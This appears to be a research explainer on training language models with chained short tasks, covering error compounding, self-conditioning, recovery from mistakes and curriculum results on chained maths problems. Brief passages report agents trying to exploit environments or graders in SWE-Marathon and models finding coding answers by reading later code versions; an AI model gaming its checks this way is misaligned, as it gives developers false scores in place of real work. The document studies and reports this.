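# Does training AI on chains of short tasks produce lasting competence at long ones?

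## Long tasks, short tasks and the idea of chaining

Task chaining is a way of training AI models on long problems, each made by joining several short problems whose answers a computer can check. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce their output one small piece of text (a token) at a time. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied chaining to school mathematics and then to software engineering, hoping to produce models that can work reliably over many steps.

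In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that solves a single school maths problem 83% of the time. When they linked five such problems so that each needed the answer to the one before, the model reached the right final answer less than 4% of the time. Practice on linked problems might well raise that figure, but it is much less clear whether the model would learn a general ability to keep a long piece of work on track or a habit that suits only chains like the ones it practised on.

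One of their chains has three links. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times Weng's earnings, and she has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much, which leaves her $5 short. Twice a week, James writes each of two friends a letter with one page for every dollar Betty is short. That comes to 1,040 pages a year, the only answer the grader checks.

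Each of the short problems is an atomic task, meaning it is self-contained and has a checkable answer. The whole sequence is a chained task, and an adapter is the small rule that turns one answer into the next problem's input, such as "multiply by ten". The tasks in a chain don't have to use each other's results, though. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) made a chained task from five randomly chosen software tasks by putting their instructions one after another and keeping each task's own tests.

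A task's horizon is the number of steps it requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. Step accuracy is the probability that a model carries out a single step correctly. Motwani and colleagues suspect that step accuracy alone does not determine how well a model does on a long chain, so they add a second factor, horizon-dependent reliability, to cover whatever else affects whether a late step is correct. If chaining teaches anything general, it probably does so by improving this second factor.

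### Why developers join short tasks

The obvious alternative is to train on tasks that are long to begin with, but there are very few of them. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) compared the public collections of training tasks for agents. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands, editing files or using other tools, with little human oversight. The largest collection holds about 50,000 tasks, and a capable model spends a median of two minutes on each. Another has 3,300 tasks of about half a minute. Long tasks existed only as test sets of tens to a few hundred items, each of which had taken experts weeks. To fill the gap, Hu and colleagues built a training collection of 1,170 tasks, but even there the median attempt lasts about 12 minutes.

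*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why long tasks are so scarce. It is a set of 20 software projects that took 11 task authors to produce. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many servers, in another programming language. A human expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task. Each task's author has to supply a working environment, a reference solution and hidden tests. Reviewers then try the task out on strong agents and set another agent to look for ways of cheating. This check is needed because in 13.8% of 1,300 attempts the agent appeared to try to exploit the environment or the grader. A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and training needs many attempts at every task.

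Prices on the open market support this. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in and around the companies that build training tasks, and several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A complex software task can cost as much as $20,000, though this is rare. Measuring long tasks is also expensive. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing skilled people at its tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged set was nearly saturated, so it would have to design even longer tasks.

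Chaining avoids most of this expense. The atomic tasks already exist and already have checkers, and a short program can join them into chains of any length. Chaining also lets the developer adjust the difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. It also learns nothing from a task it always solves, so a maths problem it has mastered is useless for further training of this kind. Linking that problem to several others can make it hard enough to be useful again.

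*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) starts from the view that short examples teach an agent to perform individual operations but not to finish a long job alone. Joining short tasks adds length, but it does not obviously add the things that make a long project hard, such as dealing with the effects of a bad design decision made on the first day. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tries to get closer to real long projects by taking its chains from the history of real software, where one proposed change (a pull request) builds on earlier ones, so the dependencies are authentic and no annotator had to invent them.

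### How a model learns from a chain

Developers mostly use two methods to train models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, often the successful attempts of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score used to come mainly from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a unit test or an answer key can replace that second model when the answer is checkable. This is called reinforcement learning with checkable (or "verifiable") rewards.

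The most common algorithm in the work on chaining is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

If every attempt in a group fails, they all score exactly the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that solves a task with probability *p*, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Hu and colleagues calculate that this happens in 66% of groups when *p* is 5%, and in 92% when it is 1%. A developer who starts with very long chains therefore wastes most of the computation. The usual remedy is a curriculum, a schedule that begins with short chains and moves to longer ones as the model improves.

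Chained maths training normally uses an outcome reward, a score based only on the final answer, so nobody has to label the steps. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that every token in an attempt then receives the same credit. If an attempt gets four links right and the fifth wrong, all of it counts as a failure, including the correct links. This affects the reasoning as well as the answer, because current models usually write out their intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. The term is unrelated to chained tasks, since a model can produce a long chain of thought on a single atomic task.

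Arguments about what training adds often use pass@k, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training raises a model's success on the first try, but the untrained model does just as well when both get 128 tries, then training has made an existing ability more dependable. That is useful, but it is less than a new skill. If the trained model stays ahead even at 128 tries, the case for a new skill is stronger.

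### Length, context and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes between long tasks, long context and long-term memory, which people often treat as the same thing. Length, or horizon, is a property of the task and means the number of steps it takes. Context is a property of the model. It is the text the model can draw on while producing the next token, and the context window is the maximum amount of that text. Memory is a property of the whole system and means that information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

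Task length, context length and long-term memory can vary independently. Five linked maths problems make a long task for a small model, yet they fit on half a page. A question about one sentence in a thousand-page file needs a huge context but perhaps only two steps. A chatbot that remembers its user's dietary preferences has long-term memory but may never face a long task.

Real agent work tends to strain all of them at once. Attempts at the *SWE-Marathon* tasks processed an average of 27 million tokens, while the largest context window among the models was one million. The model rereads much of the same text at every call, which accounts for much of that total. Still, no window holds a whole attempt, so the harness (the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools) has to shorten the history, usually by replacing older parts with a summary.

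The way a model's history is shortened can greatly affect how well it does. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 90 questions about US federal finances, to answer from a large collection of documents with a context window of only 32,000 tokens. The model got 21% right when the harness summarised the history automatically, and 56% on the same questions, with the same window, when it could choose what to summarise and when. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly used the option and did no better with it. Devoto and colleagues acknowledge that a small window is only a stand-in for a long task, but the result suggests that not every failure on long work is a failure to handle many steps. It also points to a limit of chained maths problems, which never overflow the window and so give a model no practice at working from a summary.

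### Planning and execution

A model can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by making a mistake while carrying out the right ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call choosing and ordering the steps planning, and carrying them out execution. In their example of booking a flight, planning is deciding to check times, baggage rules and reviews, then apply discounts, then compare prices. Execution is looking up each item and combining it with what is already known. They argue that when a model fails at a simple task that has been made longer, the cause is often faulty execution rather than a bad plan.

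The babysitting chain gives the model most of its plan, because the problems appear in the order it must solve them. Each problem requires a little planning, but nearly all the work that chaining adds is execution. The *SWE-Marathon* instructions state the desired outcome but don't specify how to reach it. So chained training could make a model far better at execution and still leave it unable to handle a project where nobody has laid out the steps.

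### Five tests of general competence

A shortcut earns the training reward without using the ability the task was meant to teach, and it fails when conditions change. In the babysitting chain, for example, every problem needs the answer immediately before it, so a model could hypothetically learn the rule "insert the most recent result" and do very well on all such chains without learning to keep track of anything older. Other shortcuts exploit the grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that find the solution to a coding task by looking at later versions of the same code.

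A model can score well on familiar chains whether it has learned such a rule or general competence. Finding out which it has learned requires changing something between training and testing, and five such changes are worth treating separately.

The length test uses chains longer than any in training. Success on this test is called length generalisation. Motwani and colleagues trained on chains of up to five problems, then tested on chains of six, seven and eight.

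The structure test changes which steps depend on which. Step nine might need the result of step two, or one step might need the results of two separate lines of work. Hu and colleagues draw each task as a graph of such dependencies, in which some stages can proceed in parallel and others must wait for earlier ones.

The presentation test changes how information appears but keeps the information itself the same. For example, a running total moves from a sentence into a table, or a summary replaces the original record. Developers already worry about the effect of such changes. Zhang and colleagues trained their model in three different harnesses so that it would not become tied to the conventions of any one.

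The recovery test inserts a mistake into the work so far. A competent worker notices it, or at least does not get worse because of it. Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models that reason before each answer mostly did not show this effect. Imitation may prepare models poorly for recovery, because any mistakes in the examples are the teacher's and not the model's own.

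The last test is whether the training transfers to real work that nobody assembled from pieces. *SWE-Marathon* suits this test well because Desai and colleagues looked for projects that are hard to divide into atomic tasks. In June 2026, all 13 combinations of agent and model they tried solved fewer than 30% of them. Competition maths is a weaker test of transfer because, although nobody chained the problems, they are still maths. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make and do not transfer as well to other abilities.

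A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The model that always inserts the most recent result would pass the length test at eight links or eighty, but it would fail the structure test on the first chain that needed a result from two steps back. Another model might track every dependency correctly but fail to recover from its first mistake.

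## How errors build up from step to step

If a model carries out every step of a task correctly with the same probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The horizon at which it succeeds with probability *s* is the number of steps *n* for which *p*ⁿ = *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, even though 99% would be an excellent score on most tests. It completes 69 steps half the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it completes 693 steps half the time.

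| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The horizon is much shorter if the required success rate is higher. The model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 steps 99% of the time.

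### Two readings of the same formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue that the current kind of language model is doomed. In his slides for a 2023 debate at New York University, *Do Large Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, he treated each token as a step with some chance of leaving the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer is still correct then shrinks exponentially with its length, and he thought only a major redesign could fix this.

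Sinha and colleagues start from the same formula but reach a much more optimistic conclusion. A model needs a step accuracy of 98.9% to get through 64 steps half the time, and 99.5% to get through 128. That gain of about half a percentage point doubles the length of the tasks the model can do, but someone who tested only single steps might conclude that progress had stalled. They show that the horizon can keep doubling at regular intervals even as gains in step accuracy shrink.

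Both readings are arithmetically correct, but they differ on whether the error rate will keep falling. An improvement of half a percentage point here removes half of the remaining errors, and the next doubling requires halving them again. The formula can't show whether each halving will be about as hard as the last or whether the remaining errors will be harder to remove.

Results from recent agents show how much a modest difference per step can matter. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 tasks for agents working in a command-line terminal. Most have six segments, each meant to need something the previous one produced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, their success rates were 47% and 16%. These results illustrate compounding well but don't test the formula, because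 the "typical" rate is the geometric mean of the separate segments' rates. Raising it to the sixth power has to give roughly the overall rate, even if some segments were far harder than others.

### Does step accuracy stay constant?

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that every step has the same accuracy. More generally, the chance of a flawless run is the product of the accuracies of its steps, each measured after all earlier steps went right. We therefore need to know whether a model is as accurate at step 50, after 49 correct steps, as it was at step 1. On the five linked maths problems, constant accuracy would have given a success rate of 39%, but the actual rate was below 4%, so the fall in accuracy along the chain seems to matter a lot there.

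If step accuracy is constant, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on a task where the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links, which predicts 76% on chains of 16, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, compared with a predicted 45%. Across all four of Mittal's task types, a constant-accuracy curve still fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the only alternatives tested were a straight line and a sudden threshold. Within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

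This evidence is fairly weak, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The models are old, and Mittal's projections to longer tasks don't follow from the data. With the reported step accuracy of 61%, the formula gives about 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%.

Longer tasks are not always much harder. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. As the tasks got longer, the models' average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. One likely reason is that the time a human needs can be a poor guide to how many actions an agent needs.

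It isn't obvious how to count steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 agent actions, only two of which changed anything in the outside world. The two were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, in which case the errors caused the length rather than resulting from it.

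Huang and colleagues propose measuring a task's depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing its next command. They estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit at which at least one agent succeeded. Across four existing collections of synthetic tasks, 94% of the 296 tasks that their main test model could solve needed three turns or fewer. In many cases the agent could write all its commands at once without reading any output. A chained task can therefore involve a lot of work but give a model very little practice at acting on earlier results.

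### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how far a model gets when no part of the task is hard. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Any mistake had to be one of execution, because the model got its plan from the words and the knowledge it needed from the dictionary.

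Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95% at most. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, even though the smaller ones could already do a single turn. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when each skill was tested separately, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

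Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could be because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were almost perfect with a correct history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so greater size had not cured self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

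Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from how language models learn. Training teaches models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns in the running-sum experiment. A task there counts as failed at the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes for the model to copy, so that figure depends only on how accurate the model is before its first mistake. Self-conditioning affects how many more errors follow. It matters a great deal for an agent that could still correct its mistakes, and much less for a chain in which the first uncorrected mistake loses the reward.

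Attempts to remedy this had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, because the task requires only the latest total. But on other tasks, Mittal found that models given a shortened history, with the current state carried forward, declined faster than models given the full history. Mittal attributes this to the models losing their own earlier reasoning along with the clutter. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner.

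### Does reasoning solve the problem?

Reasoning before each answer helped far more. With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and toward getting the task right. Or it may help that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Ordinary models asked to think step by step were still less accurate after earlier errors.

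Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%. That difference would be too small to notice on a test of single sums, but it makes GPT-5's horizon five times as long as Claude's.

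These results date from September 2025 and the models are several generations old, so the step counts almost certainly understate what current models can do. Sinha and colleagues say success on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are many possible actions and often several correct plans. Their measure also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. A model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so they repeated the single-turn test with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to shortcut, and again found that reasoning made a large difference.

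They looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading failed runs on three agent benchmarks. Roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) looked like self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

Newer work suggests that reasoning models are still vulnerable to mistakes in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before producing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88% on the same set, but lost about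 six points on another. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

The set-up differs from the running sum in ways that could explain the disagreement. The wrong solutions were attempts at the same problem the model had to solve, and most came from other models. A wrong solution to the same problem is probably more likely to mislead a model than a wrong total from 50 turns ago. Still, an agent that tries to fix a bug, fails and tries again faces much the same situation as the models in this experiment. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its results got steadily worse, but taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved them.

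A model's accuracy in a clean context may also be a poor guide to its accuracy after mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without two wrong answers placed in their earlier turns. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the two was 0.73, so it mostly stayed good at the problems it was good at in a clean context. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

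### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a long argument about whether reasoning models really reason. They tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models did well with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate dropped sharply to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

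A puzzle with *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. Sinha and colleagues favor this explanation, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake, which suggests that they had a plan and failed to execute it.

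Other critics blamed the test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study were impossible to solve. Models could write a program that prints the moves when he asked for one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asking for only a few moves at a time. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so the output limit can't fully explain the failures. They solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed.

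Execution errors don't explain everything in the Apple study either. One Claude model produced around 100 correct moves on a large Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves of a river-crossing puzzle. The same per-step accuracy can't explain both results, so the model must have been worse at working out what to do in the less familiar puzzle. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is pretty good evidence that models in 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps unaided, though it is poor evidence that they can't reason.

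### Learning from an expert who makes no mistakes

Robotics researchers had worked out much earlier why one mistake can lead to many. A self-driving car trained on recordings of a good driver gets no examples of what to do when it is heading for a ditch, because the good driver never heads for one. After its first mistake, the car is in a situation unlike anything in its training, and it may do badly from then on.

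Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how quickly errors can build up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step *t* is at most ε. In the worst case, it gets that step and every later one wrong, a total of *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up ε × (*T* − *t* + 1) over all the steps gives about ε*T*²/2, so the expected number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length.

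With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, independent mistakes would produce an average of one wrong step in every ten runs. The worst case is about five wrong steps per run. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of wrong steps if mistakes are independent, and roughly quadruples it in the worst case. The chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases, because they differ only after the first mistake.

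The remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, introduced a method for this called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. After several rounds, its examples include many situations that follow its own mistakes. If it is possible to recover from a mistake within a few steps, the total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the task.

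The same reasoning applies to language models. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites the 2011 paper to explain how an agent's small early deviations can grow. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts has the weakness that Ross and Bagnell described. Reinforcement learning shares DAgger's main advantage because the model trains on its own attempts, including the ones that go wrong. Unlike in DAgger, though, no expert marks the right action. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns to recover from errors only if it sometimes recovers by itself and reaches the correct answer.

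### How often models recover

The worst case in imitation learning and the formula *p*ⁿ both assume that the model never corrects its errors, which is clearly false for written reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a correct chain of thought and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%, and gave a wrong answer in only 28%. This is a serious problem for LeCun's argument, which assumes that the model cannot recover from a wrong token.

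Agents that use tools seem to recover less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn tests whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns of conversation, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

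| | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong steps later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which every error was repaired | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

Qwen3-8B repaired just under a fifth of its wrong steps on each benchmark. But it made many more mistakes on τ²-Bench, so it almost never repaired all of them in a run there. Li and Cai told the judge to be conservative about counting an error as repaired, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and stronger ones may do better.

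Repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose a model has 99% step accuracy and its repaired mistakes don't affect later steps. If it repairs 19% of its mistakes, its horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to about 85. If it repairs 90%, the horizon rises to 693, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

Li and Cai also tested whether training improves recovery. Reinforcement learning with a standard algorithm, Reinforce++, reduced the number of errors but left recovery rates largely unchanged. Their own method, ReflectPO, finds points where two attempts at the same task diverged or where an attempt began repeating itself. A stronger model writes a hint, and the agent resumes from a saved copy of the environment. Training then removes the hint, so that the agent doesn't come to depend on it, and rewards the continuation if it did better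 than the original. This raised the share of repaired steps by 2.5 percentage points over Reinforce++, a fairly small gain for a method designed to improve recovery.

The Reinforce++ result is the more worrying one for chained training. A model that completes longer chains after training may just be making fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of steps. It could still be almost as bad as before at recovering from a mistake.

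### A million steps without an error

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and have the software around it correct errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, and gave every move to a fresh copy. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

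No copy saw the long history, so neither the history's length nor any old mistakes in it could interfere. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so the design had made the assumption of constant step accuracy roughly true.

A step accuracy of 99.9% is still far too low for a million steps, because the first mistake comes after about 1,000 moves on average. So the system collected answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. If *p* is the step accuracy and *k* is the required lead, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ) in the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree with each other. With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and the whole million-step run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with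 the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The calculation depends on different samples making different mistakes. Very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confused reasoning, so the system threw them away and sampled again. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle, though the run finished without a wrong move. Sinha and colleagues had gained very little from majority voting on the running sum, perhaps because all the samples there shared the same flawed history.

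The method requires someone to know in advance how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined what counts as a step. The positions of the 20 disks fit in a few lines, which contain everything the next copy needs. Each step also has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by exact match. The right answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one, or voting will make the model more consistently wrong.

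Most long projects don't meet these conditions. Two programmers asked for the next step in redesigning a database will rarely write the same thing, and the reasons for earlier decisions don't fit in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version that divides up tasks by itself, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where the way to divide the task is also well known. A cheap model with no special training can already do a million steps of a task that divides this neatly, so chained training has the most to offer on tasks that are harder to divide.

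## Training on chained maths problems

The chains that researchers have studied most closely consist of separate maths problems, each with a known answer. This makes them a poor substitute for a real project but useful for measuring what training changes, because researchers can easily check how well a model does on each problem by itself.

Motwani and colleagues built their chains from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. When a program adds a link to a chain like the babysitting one, it changes a number in the new problem and recalculates the answer. The model gets the whole chain in one prompt, which also gives it considerable help. In one five-link example, every second instruction tells the model to substitute its last answer for a letter and write out the updated problem before solving it.

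Even with this help, the untrained model got the chain wrong. It solved the first three problems correctly and found that Peter had paid $20 for some popsicles and ice cream. In the next problem, it should have used 20 as the number of gallons of root beer that Fred had made. Instead, it made up a question about Peter buying root beer, got 5, and continued as if Fred had made 5 gallons. Its final answer was −20, and the correct one was 25. The trained model got the whole chain right. Motwani and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show a kind of mistake that can't occur on a single problem.

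Training had five stages, starting with single problems and adding one link per stage. Each later stage started from the best version of the model from the previous stage. Each stage had 200 steps and 200 problems, and the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Training used an outcome reward and Dr. GRPO, a version of the GRPO algorithm without two of its normalising terms.

The table shows the model's accuracy before and after training, alongside the accuracy expected from its score on single problems if errors were independent. The training never included chains of six or more problems.

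| Links | Before: predicted | Before: actual | After: predicted | After: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 82.79% | | 85.97% |
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% | 73.9% | 58.51% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% | 63.5% | 36.39% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.70% | 54.6% | 18.77% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.57% | 47.0% | 9.82% |
| 6 | 32.2% | 0.00% | 40.4% | 3.53% |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.79% | 34.7% | 3.17% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 0.00% | 29.8% | 2.22% |

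Accuracy on single problems rose by only three percentage points, far too little to explain the gains on chains. On pairs, training closed more than half of the gap between the actual score and the score predicted if the links were independent. On five-link chains, accuracy nearly tripled but was still under 10%, compared with a predicted 47%, and the gap in percentage points was slightly wider than before training. The figures for the longest chains also rest on very few correct answers. The percentages fit a test set of 406 eight-link chains, so 2.22% would be nine correct answers.

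Dividing the accuracy at each length by the accuracy at the previous length roughly estimates how often the model gets the new link right after getting all the earlier ones right. If errors were independent, the trained model's ratio would be 0.86 at every link. It was 0.68 at the second link, 0.62 at the third, and 0.52 at the fourth and fifth. Before training, the ratios for the same links were 0.42, 0.57, 0.33 and 0.53. So training helped a lot with the second and fourth links and a little with the third, but not with the fifth. The trained model solves more five-link chains because it gets through the first four links more often.

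### Does the order of training matter?

Motwani and colleagues also tried three simpler kinds of training, each with the same amount of computation as the curriculum.

| Training | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79% | 35.06% | 20.07% | 3.57% |
| Single problems only | 86.80% | 37.14% | 21.43% | 3.87% |
| Five-link chains only | 82.71% | 43.36% | 20.41% | 1.49% |
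| Equal mix of one to five links | 82.80% | 12.66% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Curriculum from one to five links | 85.97% | 58.51% | 36.39% | 9.82% |

Practice on single problems gave the best score on single problems but almost nothing on chains. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, on GSM8K. Its accuracy on linked pairs rose for the first 100 steps and then fell, while its accuracy on single problems kept rising. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for operations on data structures, where training on chains improved performance on both chains and single operations.

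The failure of training on five-link chains alone is harder to interpret. Motwani and colleagues attribute it to a lack of successful attempts to learn from. But if all the chains were equally hard, a model that succeeds 3.57% of the time would get at least one success in 44% of groups of 16 attempts. The real share is lower because some chains are much harder than others, but the model probably still had some successes to learn from.

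The mixed training cut the model's accuracy on pairs from 35% to 13%, though Motwani and colleagues say only that it brought no improvement. Scarce rewards can't explain the drop, because two fifths of the mix consisted of single problems and pairs, which the model often solved. The run may have gone wrong, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that mixing lengths can't work.

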